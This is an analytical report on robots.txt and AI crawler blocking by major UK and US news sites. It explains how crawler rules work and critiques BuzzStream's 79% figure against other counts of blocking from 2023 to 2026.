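# How many top news sites block AI crawlers, and what blocking achieves

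## What it means for a news site to block an AI crawler

*Which News Sites Block AI Crawlers in 2025?*, a study by the digital PR software firm BuzzStream, found that 79% of almost 100 top news websites in the UK and US refuse at least one bot that collects pages for training AI models, and 71% refuse at least one that fetches pages for live answers. Tobitt (2026) reported the 79% figure in January in the trade publication Press Gazette, in *Eight in ten of world’s biggest news websites now block AI training*.

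A crawler, or bot, is a program that fetches web pages automatically. Many site owners use a plain text file called robots.txt to ask particular bots not to fetch certain pages. Here, a site "blocks" a bot when its owner uses robots.txt to ask that bot not to fetch any page on the site. Zyte's *75% of the web uses robots.txt*, a 2026 survey by a web-scraping company, found such a file on 75.8% of the 11,100 popular sites it covered. BuzzStream read the files of the big news sites and looked for rules against 11 names connected with AI.

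### How a robots.txt file works

The Dutch software developer Martijn Koster proposed the robots.txt format in 1994, when search engines were beginning to index the web. It remained an informal convention until 2022, when the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets many of the internet's technical standards, published a formal version, *RFC 9309*, by Koster, Illyes and colleagues. *RFC 9309* specifies how a bot should read a robots.txt file.

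The file is always named robots.txt and sits at the top level of the site, so any bot can find it. It applies only to the host it sits on, so Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, tells site owners to repeat a refusal on every subdomain. A newspaper that publishes its recipes on a separate subdomain needs a second file there. Bots may use a stored copy but should not rely on one more than 24 hours old, so an edit can take a day to take effect.

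Inside the file, lines form groups. A group opens with one or more User-agent lines, each carrying the name of a bot, and continues with rules: Disallow lines for paths the bot should leave alone, and Allow lines for paths it may fetch. (A path is the part of a page's address that comes after the site's name.) A bot that complies works through the file like this:

1. It looks for groups that carry its own name, ignoring capital letters, and merges them if there are several.
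2. If it finds none, it turns to the wildcard group, which has an asterisk in place of a name. If the file has no wildcard group either, no rules apply.
3. Within its group it compares the page's path with the path in each rule, starting from the first character, and applies the longest one that matches. Allow wins a tie, and a page that matches no rule is open.

The rule `Disallow: /` disallows a whole site because every path begins with a slash. A site can make exceptions with Allow lines that have longer paths, because the longest matching path takes precedence.

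Suppose a newspaper publishes this file:

```
User-agent: GPTBot
Disallow: /

User-agent: OAI-SearchBot
Allow: /

User-agent: *
Disallow: /account/
Allow: /account/help/
```

GPTBot, which collects pages for training OpenAI's models, may not fetch any of the newspaper's pages. OAI-SearchBot, which serves ChatGPT's search feature, may fetch all of them, including the account pages, because a bot with its own group ignores the wildcard group. An owner who wants the general rules to apply to OAI-SearchBot has to copy them into its group. Googlebot, Google's search crawler, has no group of its own here, so it follows the wildcard group. It may fetch everything except the account pages, and within those it may still fetch the help pages, because `/account/help/` is the longer match. The same rules apply to ClaudeBot, Anthropic's training crawler, and GPTBot is the only training crawler the newspaper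 blocks.

In the example, OpenAI still obtains the newspaper's articles through OAI-SearchBot, even though the newspaper blocks GPTBot. OpenAI treats the two crawlers as independent settings, and if a site allows both, OpenAI may use a single crawl for both search and training. Blocking GPTBot tells OpenAI not to train on the articles, but the newspaper relies on OpenAI to keep the articles it collects for search out of training.

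Site owners also make mistakes. Anthony Katsur, chief executive of the advertising standards body IAB Tech Lab, told a London event in January 2026 that his organisation had reviewed a large share of publishers' commands to AI bots and found, as Tobitt quotes him, "a lot of typos or a lot of misconfigurations". A command that misspells a bot's name doesn't block that bot. Another mistake is a full refusal under the asterisk, which blocks every crawler, including Google's search crawler. *Robots for AI crawlers*, a guide for site owners from specification.website, lists this as a common mistake.

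A robots.txt file cannot stop a bot from crawling a site. Koster and colleagues state that its rules "are not a form of access authorization" and recommend measures such as password protection to owners who need real control. They add that listing a path in the public file makes the path discoverable, so robots.txt is a poor place to hide anything. Zyte compares the file to a sign on a gate rather than a lock. Finding out which bots obey the file requires checking server logs.

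### Three jobs and the bots that do them

AI companies fetch pages for different purposes, and the large ones now use a different bot name for each purpose. A training crawler collects pages that may be used to build a model. A search-index crawler collects pages so that an AI search product can find and link to them later. A user-triggered fetcher opens a page in response to a question a user has just asked. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google publish the names of their bots. The table's names for the bots of Perplexity, an AI search company, come from *AI Crawler Access for AEO and GEO* (Mehri, Ebadi and colleagues, 2026), a study of robots.txt files at start-up companies.

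| Company | Training | Search index | User-triggered fetch |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPTBot | OAI-SearchBot | ChatGPT-User |
| Anthropic | ClaudeBot | Claude-SearchBot | Claude-User |
| Perplexity | none | PerplexityBot | Perplexity-User |
| Google | no separate crawler; Google-Extended controls use | Googlebot | Google-Agent |

Perplexity's row has an empty cell because, according to BuzzStream, the company has no training bot and uses PerplexityBot only to surface and link to websites. Google-Agent, the newest name in the table, is for AI agents that browse and carry out tasks for a user. Google's *Changelog* dates it to March 2026, after BuzzStream's count.

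The effect of blocking a bot depends on whether it collects training data or supports search. A site that blocks GPTBot or ClaudeBot asks to be left out of training data, and this does not affect its place in search results. Anthropic says the request covers a site's "future materials", so it does not apply to pages ClaudeBot has already collected. A site that blocks OAI-SearchBot is left out of ChatGPT's search answers, though OpenAI may still show it as a navigational link. Anthropic warns that blocking Claude-SearchBot may make a site less visible in users' search results and make those results less accurate.

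The companies differ on whether user-triggered fetchers must follow robots.txt. Anthropic commits to honouring the file for all three of its bots, so a site that blocks Claude-User stops Claude from opening its pages in response to a question. OpenAI says robots.txt rules "may not apply" to ChatGPT-User because a person triggers the visit. PPC Land's *OpenAI revises ChatGPT crawler documentation with significant policy changes* reports that on 9 December 2025 OpenAI removed the wording that had committed ChatGPT-User to robots.txt. Google says its common crawlers always respect the file, but it limits this guarantee to automatic crawls and puts user-triggered fetchers in a separate class.

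The reasoning has some merit, since a fetcher that opens one page for one person does roughly what a browser does, and nobody expects a browser to consult robots.txt. The distinction matters less to a publisher, because the text ends up in a chatbot's answer whichever bot fetched it. OpenAI does not currently commit to following a rule against ChatGPT-User. BuzzStream's "retrieval" category, the basis of the 71% figure, groups ChatGPT-User and Perplexity-User with OAI-SearchBot, for which OpenAI does honor blocks.

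BuzzStream looked for two older Anthropic names alongside ClaudeBot: anthropic-ai, which it marked as a "legacy" training name, and Claude-Web, which it counted as a live-retrieval bot. Mehri and colleagues also class anthropic-ai as a legacy name. Neither anthropic-ai nor Claude-Web is on Anthropic's current list, which consists of ClaudeBot, Claude-SearchBot and Claude-User. Judging by the jobs BuzzStream assigned to them, ClaudeBot appears to have replaced anthropic-ai, and Claude-User to have replaced Claude-Web, though Anthropic's page does not pair old names with new. A site that refuses only Claude-Web still allows Claude-User to open its articles, unless its wildcard group refuses all bots. The old rule is still some evidence of what the site's owner wanted when they wrote it.

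Common Crawl, a nonprofit, uses a bot called CCBot to copy large parts of the web into a free online archive that holds thousands of terabytes. AI developers have used the archive as training material, and BuzzStream gives early versions of ChatGPT as an example. Surveys therefore classify CCBot as a training crawler, although Common Crawl sells no chatbot. A publisher that blocks CCBot is trying to keep its pages from every developer who might download the archive, including those whose own crawlers it doesn't know about.

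### Names with no crawler behind them

Google-Extended and Applebot-Extended, two of the six names that BuzzStream counted as training bots, never visit a website. Sites list them in robots.txt to control how Google and Apple may use pages that the companies' other bots have fetched.

Google introduced Google-Extended in September 2023. *Explaining Google-Extended* (Rijo, 2026) recounts that Google uses shared machinery to fetch pages for search and AI, and that publishers wanted a way to refuse AI use without disappearing from search. According to Google, Google-Extended has no user-agent string of its own, so no crawler uses that name when it requests a page. Google says it works "in a control capacity". Googlebot still fetches the page, and the Google-Extended rules determine whether Google's other systems may use the copy.

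A site that blocks Google-Extended refuses two uses of its pages. The first is training future versions of Gemini, the models behind Google's chatbot and Vertex AI, a service Google sells to developers. The second is grounding, in which Google gives the model pages from its search index when a user asks a question, so that the answer draws on current text. BuzzStream classified Google-Extended under training alone, but blocking it also withdraws a site from live answers in the Gemini chatbot. Google says that blocking it affects neither a site's inclusion in Google Search nor its ranking there. The rules can also apply to part of a site, so a publisher could, as Rijo points out, offer Gemini its back catalogue and withhold current reporting.

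Even if a news site refuses Google-Extended, Google can still use its reporting in AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries shown with search results, and in AI Mode, its conversational form of search. Google counts both features as search. In *AI features and your website*, it calls AI "integral to how Search functions" and concludes that the rules for Googlebot, the crawler that indexes sites for search, apply. An owner who wants to limit what appears in these features can tag individual pages with nosnippet, which withholds extracts, or noindex, which withholds the page, but both tags also affect ordinary search results. Refusing Googlebot outright would do more harm to the site's presence in search, because it blocks the crawler that indexes the site. Google began testing a separate switch for its AI search features in June 2026, according to its *New opportunities, control and insights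 for website owners*.

Apple has a similar arrangement. According to PPC Land's *Apple rewrites Applebot rules to feed Siri AI*, Applebot does the crawling, and Applebot-Extended only determines how Apple may use what Applebot has collected. Blocking Applebot-Extended keeps a site's content out of the training of Apple's models, but Siri can still use that content to answer general-knowledge questions. Apple directs owners who want to prevent this to the nosnippet tag. Neither measure stops Applebot from visiting the site.

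A publisher that blocks GPTBot can check its server logs to see whether the bot stayed away. Compliance with a control name such as Google-Extended is harder to check. Googlebot's visits look the same whether or not the site refuses Google-Extended, so the publisher has to trust what Google says about how it uses the copied pages. Publishers also have to trust AI companies to honour a newer robots.txt signal against AI training in general, which Anthropic began to recognise on 30 October 2026.

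### Blocking at the network level

A site can also block a crawler at the network level. Its own server or its content delivery network (a company such as Cloudflare or Akamai, whose machines stand between a site and its visitors) recognises the bot's request and returns an error instead of the article, so the block does not depend on the bot's cooperation. OpenAI treats robots.txt and network-level blocking as separate layers in its advice to advertisers whose pages its crawlers cannot reach. The crawlers obey robots.txt voluntarily, but a bot-protection service can turn them away even if robots.txt allows them.

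Harry Clarkson-Bennett, who runs search strategy at The Telegraph, told BuzzStream that blocking through robots.txt is "almost wholly ineffective" and has to happen at the content delivery network to work. This is one practitioner's sweeping judgement, since several companies commit in writing to following the file, but it explains why some publishers use both methods.

A network-level block depends on the site's ability to identify the program making a request. Programs send a name with their requests, but any program can send any name. OpenAI therefore publishes the internet addresses its bots use, and Google offers a further check on the host name behind an address. A site can use these to confirm that a visitor calling itself Googlebot is Googlebot. They don't help against a bot that poses as an ordinary browser and keeps changing its address. Clarkson-Bennett describes such evasion as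 a familiar problem and mentions a remedy called fingerprinting, which identifies a program by technical traits other than the name it gives.

Blocking a crawler's addresses can also interfere with robots.txt. Anthropic advises site owners not to rely on address blocking, because a bot that cannot reach the site cannot read the file. Koster and colleagues specify that if a server answers the request for robots.txt with an error code in the 400s, such as 403 for "forbidden", the bot may try any page, as if the file did not exist. If the code is in the 500s, which signals a fault in the server, the bot must treat the whole site as off limits.

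Researchers who follow the same convention can also mistake a site that blocks crawlers for an open one. When Mehri and colleagues requested robots.txt from 600 start-up sites, seven replied with codes that may have come from a firewall, and the standard required the researchers to record all seven as open to every bot. A news site that blocks AI crawlers at its content delivery network but doesn't mention them in robots.txt would look just as open.

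## The January 2026 count of UK and US news sites

BuzzStream sells software that people in digital PR, link building and content promotion use to compile press lists and pitch stories to journalists. Vince Nero, the firm's director of content marketing, wrote the study for these customers, many of whom now want their brands to appear in chatbot answers. They had reason to ask whether coverage on a site that blocks AI bots is still worth having, and Nero advised them not to avoid such sites. The firm has no obvious stake in whether the figure is high or low, but the study is a marketing article, and Nero uses only two sentences to explain how he chose the sites.

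### The sites, the names and the date

Nero took the 50 biggest news sites in the UK and the 50 biggest in the US, ranked by share of traffic in data from SimilarWeb, a web analytics company. He merged the lists, removed duplicates, and looked in each site's robots.txt file for rules against 11 names, which he sorted into three groups.

| Name in robots.txt | BuzzStream's group | Sites blocking it |
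|---|---|---|
| CCBot | Training | 75% |
| anthropic-ai | Training | 72% |
| ClaudeBot | Training | 69% |
| PerplexityBot | Indexing | 67% |
| Claude-Web | Retrieval | 66% |
| GPTBot | Training | 62% |
| Applebot-Extended | Training | 61% |
| OAI-SearchBot | Retrieval | 49% |
| Google-Extended | Training | 46% |
| ChatGPT-User | Retrieval | 40% |
| Perplexity-User | Retrieval | 17% |

The 79% in the headline is based on the six training names, and the 71% is based on the four retrieval names. BuzzStream also reports that 14% of the sites block all 11 names and 18% block none.

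BuzzStream gives no date for the data. The article's title says 2025, and Nero credits the idea to the search marketing firm Screaming Frog, which analysed UK sites in July 2025. Tobitt reported the results on 22 January 2026, and "January 2026" refers to that news report. Nero probably read the robots.txt files in the second half of 2025 or the first weeks of January. It isn't clear whether he read them before or after 9 December, when OpenAI stopped promising that ChatGPT-User would follow robots.txt.

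Nero also doesn't say exactly what counted as a block. A search for the 11 names alone would miss sites that use the asterisk wildcard to refuse all bots, and he doesn't say whether he allowed for this. Nor does he say whether a rule against a single folder was enough for a site to count as blocking. The wildcard matters more now than it did at the time of the count. *The Wall Street Journal joins a growing list of publishers disallowing bots* (Deck, 2026) reported in November that the Journal now disallows bots by default. The Journal already blocked all 11 names in BuzzStream's count, so repeating the count would show no change there, even though the Journal's policy is now much broader.

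### Which sites block everything, and which block nothing

In the BuzzStream data that Tobitt reported, 17 of the 50 biggest sites blocked all 11 crawler names: the BBC's two domains, The New York Times, the Daily Mail, The Telegraph, Sky News, AP News, the New York Post, Newsweek, NBC News, The Wall Street Journal, Metro, Business Insider, ABC News, BuzzFeed, HuffPost and The Hill. Seven allowed all 11: Fox News, The Independent, GB News, Substack, the Standard, the Drudge Report and Politico. Political leaning doesn't explain the split, since Fox News and GB News allow the same crawlers that the New York Post and The Telegraph block.

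The other 26 sites blocked some bots and allowed others. Eight of the 50 sites allowed Anthropic's training bot, the fewest for any bot, and nine allowed CCBot, the second fewest. So 82% of the 50 biggest sites blocked CCBot, compared with 75% of the full list, which means the smaller sites must block it less often.

BuzzStream's article includes a table of the 25 biggest sites with a "yes", "partial" or "no" for each group of bots. Nero doesn't define "partial", but presumably it means that a site blocks some bots in the group and not others. Three sites, Fox News, The Independent and GB News, have "no" in every column, and all three are among Tobitt's seven. Ten sites, including CNN, The Sun and USA Today, have "partial" for retrieval, so the most common arrangement among the 25 is to block some live-answer bots and allow others. The Guardian is unusual in having a "yes" for training and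 a "no" for both retrieval and indexing. It can block training while allowing live answers because the AI companies use separate bot names for each.

### British and American sites

| Share of sites blocking | UK | US |
|---|---|---|
| At least one training name | 77% | 81% |
| At least one retrieval name | 71% | 75% |
| PerplexityBot | 71% | 63% |
| Google-Extended | 29% | 58% |

Because the lists are short, the gaps in the first two rows amount to only about two sites each, and the gap for PerplexityBot to about four. The only large gap is in the last row, where twice as many American sites as British ones block Google-Extended. Nero found no clear reason for it, and mentions that publishers in both countries have sued AI companies. Search Engine Journal's *Most Major News Publishers Block AI Training & Retrieval Bots* suggests different business relationships with Google or different views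 of the risk from Gemini, but concludes that the reason can't be determined from the data.

Across the merged list, 46% of sites block Google-Extended. This is well above the British rate and well below the American one, so the combined figure does not represent either country well.

### What the 79% means

The headline 79% is the share of sites that block at least one of the six training names, so a site that blocks only CCBot counts the same as one that blocks all six. The share of sites blocking each name ranges from 46% for Google-Extended to 75% for CCBot, with an average of 64%. Nero wrongly describes the 79% as an average, writing that "on average, about 80% of sites" don't want their data used for training.

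For most practical purposes, the rates for single names are more useful. In robots.txt, 62% of these sites block GPTBot, which collects training data for OpenAI, and 46% disallow the use of their articles to train Google's Gemini models. The rates for all 11 names add up to 624%, so the average site blocks about six of them.

Press Gazette's headline, "Eight in ten of world's biggest news websites now block AI training bots", omits "at least one" and refers to the whole world, though the count covered only the UK and US. Tobitt's article includes both qualifications. Search Engine Journal keeps "at least one" for both figures, but its title refers to "publishers", while BuzzStream counted sites. The difference matters because the BBC appears twice among the 17 sites that block everything, and The Wall Street Journal and the New York Post share an owner, News Corp.

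Tobitt compares the new result with Press Gazette's February 2024 count, in which 61 of 106 sites blocked at least one AI crawler of any kind. The closer match in BuzzStream's data would be 82%, the share of sites that block at least one of the 11 named crawlers in any group.

### Two retired names

Two of the 11 names, anthropic-ai and Claude-Web, belong to bots that Anthropic no longer runs. 404 Media's *Websites are Blocking the Wrong AI Scrapers* (2024) reported that hundreds of sites, including Reuters and the Condé Nast magazines, blocked these two names but not ClaudeBot, the company's actual crawler. The Data Provenance Initiative, a research group that had studied robots.txt files, made the finding but could not establish where the two names came from. Site owners had apparently been copying block lists from one another. Robb Knight, a software developer, told 404 Media that The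 Wall Street Journal and many other News Corp sites blocked "Perplexity-ai", a bot he could find no trace of. He guessed that someone at one News Corp title had added the name and that the others had copied the file.

After the story appeared, an Anthropic spokesperson told 404 Media that the company no longer used either of the old names and had set ClaudeBot to obey any existing rule against them. If so, a site that listed only the old names was still blocking ClaudeBot. Anthropic's current help page doesn't mention this, so it's unclear whether ClaudeBot still obeys those rules.

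Excluding the retired name anthropic-ai would lower the 79% figure by at most four percentage points, because 75% of the sites block CCBot. If CCBot were also excluded, on the ground that Common Crawl builds no models, the figure would still be at least 69%, the share of sites that block ClaudeBot. That share is close to the 72% that block anthropic-ai, which suggests that most of the big news sites have updated their blocks to reflect Anthropic's change of names.

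The 71% for retrieval is weaker because it includes Claude-Web, a name no longer in use. More sites block Claude-Web (66%) than any of the other three names (49%, 40% and 17%). Based on the published figures, the share of sites that block at least one retrieval name still in use could be anywhere from 49% to 71%. It would be 49% if every site that blocks ChatGPT-User or Perplexity-User also blocks OAI-SearchBot, and 71% if every site that blocks Claude-Web also blocks at least one of the other three.

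Claude-Web is arguably in the wrong group as well. According to Anthropic's 2024 statement, a rule against Claude-Web restrains ClaudeBot, the training crawler.

OpenAI doesn't promise that ChatGPT-User will obey robots.txt, and Search Engine Journal reports that robots.txt generally doesn't apply to Perplexity-User. OAI-SearchBot is therefore the only one of the four retrieval names that is both in use and covered by its operator's promise to obey. Just under half of the sites block it.

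The case for a high figure is stronger than this suggests, though, because BuzzStream put PerplexityBot in a separate group, "indexing". PerplexityBot does much the same job for Perplexity as OAI-SearchBot does for ChatGPT, and 67% of the sites block it. So at least two-thirds of these sites block a current bot that supplies material for live AI answers. "About seven in ten" is close to the truth, but it can't be established from the four names in BuzzStream's retrieval group.

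The retired name weakens another of Nero's conclusions even more. He had expected many sites to refuse training and allow live retrieval, but found that roughly seven in ten refused both, and inferred that publishers firmly oppose AI even at the risk of losing visitors. A site that copied an old list containing both Anthropic names would count as refusing both training and live retrieval, whatever its owner thought about live answers. OpenAI's bots allow a cleaner test because each has a single purpose. Of the sites, 62% block GPTBot, the training crawler, and 49% block OAI-SearchBot, the search crawler, so at least 13% block the training crawler and allow the search crawler.

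The gap is far wider for Perplexity, with 67% of sites blocking PerplexityBot and 17% blocking Perplexity-User. Many sites probably just haven't added Perplexity-User to their block lists, since it is hard to believe that half of the big news sites object to Perplexity's index but welcome its fetcher.

### Figures that don't agree

BuzzStream's percentages don't match the description of 50 sites per country. With 50 sites, each site is worth two percentage points, so every share would be an even number, but seven of the eight national shares in the table above are odd. Of the list sizes from 45 to 50, only 48 can produce all eight shares. For example, 37 of 48 sites is 77%, and 14 of 48 is 29%. Nero doesn't mention dropping two sites from each country. Perhaps their servers refused his request for the file.

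The merged list must also be shorter than "almost 100". If 14 of 48 British sites and 28 of 48 American sites block Google-Extended, at most 42 sites on the merged list do. BuzzStream puts the merged share at 46%, so the list can have no more than 92 sites. Between 80 and 92, the only size that fits every percentage BuzzStream gives for the merged list is 87. On a list of 87, the 79% is 69 sites and the 71% is 62.

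The figures for sites that block everything conflict more seriously. BuzzStream's 14% would be 12 sites out of 87, or 14 if the list had a full 100, but Tobitt names 17 in the top 50 alone. The two figures can't both be right, because the merged list includes those 50 sites.

The problem seems to lie with one crawler, Perplexity-User, which a site must block in order to block all 11. BuzzStream's 17% amounts to about 15 sites. Tobitt reports that 32 of the 50 biggest sites permit Perplexity-User, so 18 block it, which is already more than BuzzStream has for the whole list. BuzzStream's own table of the 25 biggest sites is consistent with Tobitt's count. Eight sites in the table have a "yes" for all three groups, and all eight are among the 17. People.com has a "yes" for training and retrieval but a "no" for indexing, which would make it the eighteenth site to block Perplexity-User.

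If Tobitt's numbers are correct, at least 17 of about 87 sites (roughly 20%) block everything, and at least 21% block Perplexity-User. The error would not affect the 79%, because Perplexity-User isn't a training bot. It could change the 71% only if some site blocked Perplexity-User and no other retrieval bot. The headline figures are therefore more reliable than the 14%, which needs a warning wherever it is repeated.

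### What the lists include and leave out

Sites made the lists because of their traffic, so the lists include several that few people would call newspapers or broadcasters. The 25 biggest include Yahoo, Yahoo Finance, MSN, Google News and Mumsnet, a British forum for parents. Substack, which hosts newsletters, and the Drudge Report, which consists mainly of links, are in the top 50. If MSN blocks a crawler, that reflects Microsoft's policy much more than the policies of the publishers whose stories MSN carries.

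In BuzzStream's table, 22 of the 25 biggest sites (88%) block at least one AI training crawler. Leaving out the two Yahoo sites, MSN, Google News and Mumsnet barely changes the share, which falls to 17 of 20 (85%).

BuzzStream didn't check for Claude-User or Claude-SearchBot, although Anthropic's help page already listed both in October 2025. The study therefore can't show how many news sites keep their articles out of Claude's live answers. A casual reader may miss this gap because the study reports a figure of 66% for Claude-Web.

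It also omits the bots of Meta, Amazon and ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok. IPTC's *AI preferences and opt-out signals*, a survey by a technical standards body for the news media, found that 38.5% of the sites it checked block ByteDance's Bytespider, slightly more than the share that block GPTBot. About three in ten block Amazonbot, and a similar share block Meta-ExternalAgent.

A site could block all 11 bots on BuzzStream's list and still be open to Amazon's and Meta's, the two busiest AI bots in figures from 51Degrees, a data company whose clients include media, retail and telecoms firms. *Amazon and Meta AI bots account for most website visits* (Brooker, 2026) reports that on 29 May 2026 Amazon's bot made 6.43 million visits to the sites 51Degrees monitors, and Meta's made 4.23 million. Together they made 63% of the visits by the 72 AI-related bots in the data. ClaudeBot made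 about 288,000 visits and OpenAI's search bot about 129,000. The pattern on news sites alone may differ.

Checking for more crawlers could only raise the number of sites that block at least one and lower the number that block them all. BuzzStream left out Googlebot, which also supplies AI Overviews. Nero writes in a later BuzzStream article, *Do News Publishers That Block AI Crawlers Get Cited Less Often*, that none of the news sites blocks Googlebot, so including it would probably bring the number that block every crawler to zero.

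## Other counts of news sites' robots.txt files, 2023 to 2026

Since 2023, more than a dozen researchers, journalists and companies have counted the news sites whose robots.txt files block AI crawlers. Their results range from about 14% of sites to 88%, mostly because they chose different sites and defined a block differently. Change over time explains less of the range than Press Gazette's comparison of 2024 with 2026 suggests.

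### The first counts

Before August 2023, news sites had few AI bots they could name in robots.txt. OpenAI released GPTBot on 7 August with instructions for blocking it, and Google introduced Google-Extended on 28 September. For *Evolution of AI bot blocking news websites*, Krantz collected Internet Archive copies of the 50 biggest US news sites' robots.txt files for the first day of each month from January 2023 to April 2024. Until September 2023, a few of the sites blocked CCBot, and none blocked any other AI bot on Krantz's list. Many blocked GPTBot in September and October, and Swedish news sites did much the same. Krantz found no explanation for the timing, but OpenAI's August instructions are the obvious one.

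Journalist Ben Welsh's tracker checks the robots.txt files of over 1,100 news publishers twice a day. About three-quarters of the publishers are American. FlowingData (2023) reported in October that 532 of 1,147 publishers (46.4%) refused OpenAI, Google's AI or Common Crawl. beSpacific's *Who blocks OpenAI, Google AI and Common Crawl?* reported a later count of 546 of 1,149 (47.5%).

For the Reuters Institute, a journalism research centre in Oxford, Fletcher (2024), in *How Many News Websites Block AI Crawlers?*, studied the 15 most widely used online news sources in each of ten countries. Fletcher read their archived robots.txt files for every available day of 2023. At the end of the year, 48% of the sites blocked OpenAI's crawlers and 24% blocked Google-Extended. The share blocking OpenAI's crawlers ranged from 79% in the US to 20% in Mexico and Poland, and the share blocking Google-Extended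 ranged from 60% in Germany to 7% in Poland and Spain. Each national figure is based on very few sites. The 79% is 11 sites out of 14, because the December data for the US lack The Washington Post, and the 7% is one site out of 15.

Originality AI, a start-up that makes AI-detection software, got a higher figure for the US a few weeks later. According to *Most Top News Sites Block AI Bots* (2024), more than 88% of about 40 top American outlets were blocking training crawlers in mid-January, and right-wing outlets were the main exception.

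For Press Gazette's own count, Maher (2024), in *Revealed*, merged the trade publication's top-50 rankings for the UK, the US and the world into a list of 106 sites and checked each robots.txt file by hand. Sixty-one sites blocked at least one AI bot, and all of them except the news agency Reuters blocked GPTBot. Reuters blocked only Google's and Anthropic's user-agent names.

### Whether blocking rose from 58% to 79%

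Tobitt compared that result, 61 of 106 (58%), with BuzzStream's 79% and concluded that blocking had increased over two years. The two counts covered different sites and different bots, so the 21-percentage-point difference may not come only from an increase in blocking.

Maher's nine bots did not include Common Crawl's CCBot, although the Reuters Institute reported that about 40% of the publishers in Welsh's tracker were blocking it at the time. A site that blocked only CCBot therefore counted as open in Maher's 2024 count but as blocking in BuzzStream's study, where CCBot was the most commonly blocked bot. The two studies also used different lists of sites. Maher's drew on a world ranking as well as British and American ones, though Tobitt describes it as a list of UK and US sites.

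A fairer test is to compare the names that appear in both counts.

| Name in robots.txt | Maher, February 2024 | BuzzStream, reported January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| GPTBot | 57% | 62% |
| Google-Extended | about 25% | 46% |
| PerplexityBot | 3% | 67% |
| ClaudeBot | 1% | 69% |

The rate for GPTBot is only five points higher, and a different list of sites could easily account for that. The rates for the other three names rose too far for the choice of sites to explain. In 2024, only The New York Times on Maher's list blocked ClaudeBot, and only MSN, CNBC and The Hill blocked PerplexityBot. Maher's figures average about 1.2 blocked bots per site out of nine, while BuzzStream's average about six out of 11. The clearest change between the two counts is therefore the increase in the number of bots each site blocks. The evidence that more sites block any bots at all is much weaker.

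Some publishers changed their policies between the two counts. In February 2024 Reach, which owns the Mirror and the Express, allowed AI bots on all of its sites that Maher checked. In BuzzStream's later table, both papers' sites block training bots and some retrieval bots. Because Reach owns several big titles, one decision by the company can change the results for several sites on a list of this length. Fox News, The Independent, the Standard, GB News, Politico and the Drudge Report were open to AI bots in both counts.

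A different baseline would turn the 21-point rise into a fall. The share of top US outlets that block at least one training crawler was 88% in Originality AI's count and 81% in BuzzStream's later one. Similarly, Fletcher's US rate for OpenAI was 79% at the end of 2023, while BuzzStream's later rate for GPTBot was 62%. These differences don't show that American news sites have become less likely to block AI crawlers. Fletcher's rate covers 14 sites and treats a rule against ChatGPT-User, or against all crawlers, as a block on OpenAI, while BuzzStream's 62% includes British sites. The 21-point rise has the same weaknesses, so it isn't a reliable measure of the change either.

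### Series that follow the same sites

Following one list of sites over time removes most of these problems. Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao did this in *Is Misinformation More Open?* (2025) with 3,369 news sites that Media Bias/Fact Check, which rates news outlets, considers reliable. They looked for complete refusals of 63 AI bots in six Internet Archive snapshots, four months apart.

The share of these sites that disallowed at least one AI bot rose from 23% in September 2023 to 50% in January 2024 and nearly 60% in May 2025.

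| Share of reputable sites refusing | Sept 2023 | Jan 2024 | May 2024 | Sept 2024 | Jan 2025 | May 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPTBot | 16% | 45% | 53% | 52% | 52% | 52% |
| CCBot | 5% | 33% | 41% | 43% | 48% | 48% |
| Google-Extended | – | 31% | 39% | 43% | 43% | 44% |
| anthropic-ai | – | 4% | 11% | 19% | 39% | 43% |

The blocking rate for GPTBot stopped rising in May 2024, nine months after the bot's release. Most of the sites that were going to refuse OpenAI had evidently done so by then. The rate for anthropic-ai doubled between September 2024 and January 2025, although Anthropic had already told 404 Media that it no longer used that name. Much of the jump probably came from copied lists or shared software, not from thousands of editors separately deciding to refuse a retired bot. Other changes look more deliberate. In July 2024, a month after press reports that PerplexityBot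 had disobeyed robots.txt, 26 sites that had given it partial access refused it altogether.

The gap between the share of sites that block at least one AI bot and the share that block GPTBot also widened. In May 2025, at least 7% of the sites blocked some AI bot but not GPTBot. Among Maher's 106 sites, only Reuters did.

Zhao and Berman (2025), in *Strategic Response of News Publishers to Generative AI*, also followed the same sites over time, using the HTTP Archive, which stores regular copies of web pages and robots.txt files. About 75% of their 30 newspaper sites blocked an OpenAI crawler at some point. The sites began blocking in mid-2023 and later added Anthropic's and Perplexity's bots. Some publishers removed their blocks in 2024, while Fletcher had found no such reversals in 2023.

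These series suggest a more modest rise than the jump from 58% to 79%. Blocking rose steeply from August 2023 to early 2024 and then slowed. From January 2024 to May 2025, the share of reputable sites that blocked at least one AI bot grew by about ten points, while sites kept adding bots to their block lists.

The later period is harder to judge because the longer of the two series stops in May 2025. *Robots.txt as strategic intent*, a July 2026 count by the Financial Times's consultancy, FT Strategies, found that 39 of 70 large publishers (56%) fully block GPTBot. That is almost exactly the rate Maher found two and a half years earlier, though for a different list of sites. Individual sites still change. Fox News, which was open in both of the counts that Press Gazette reported, began to block eight training crawlers between 19 and 25 November 2026, according to AnswerIndex's census of the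 10,000 most popular websites, *Six days on, blocking barely moved and llms.txt is flat* (2026).

### Why the choice of sites matters so much

*Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (2025) reports the lowest figure for news. In its data from Common Crawl's archive, just over 14% of "News & Politics" sites block GPTBot. That category includes far more than the well-known sites on a top-50 list. The rate is still well above the 4.0% for shopping sites.

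Large news publishers block more than small ones. Zhao and Berman's 75% is for 30 high-traffic newspapers, and the rate fell below 60% when they widened the list to the top 500 news sites. Across the web as a whole, popularity seems to make little difference. Thunderbit, a company that sells scraping software, found blocking rates of 19% to 23% whether it looked at the top 100 sites or those ranked 5,001 to 10,000.

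Blocking rates also vary by type of outlet. Fletcher found that 57% of newspapers and magazines blocked OpenAI at the end of 2023, compared with 48% of broadcasters and 31% of outlets that began online. A sample of mostly print titles will therefore produce a higher rate than one of mostly digital start-ups.

Almost every international count shows large differences between countries, though the samples are often small or rough. In October 2026, Atalaya AI's *We checked 751 popular sites in Mexico, the US and Canada* found that 29.3% of popular sites of all kinds in its US sample blocked at least one training crawler, compared with 20.2% in Mexico and 13.2% in Canada. The "US" sample consists of .com, .gov and .edu domains, so it includes companies from other countries.

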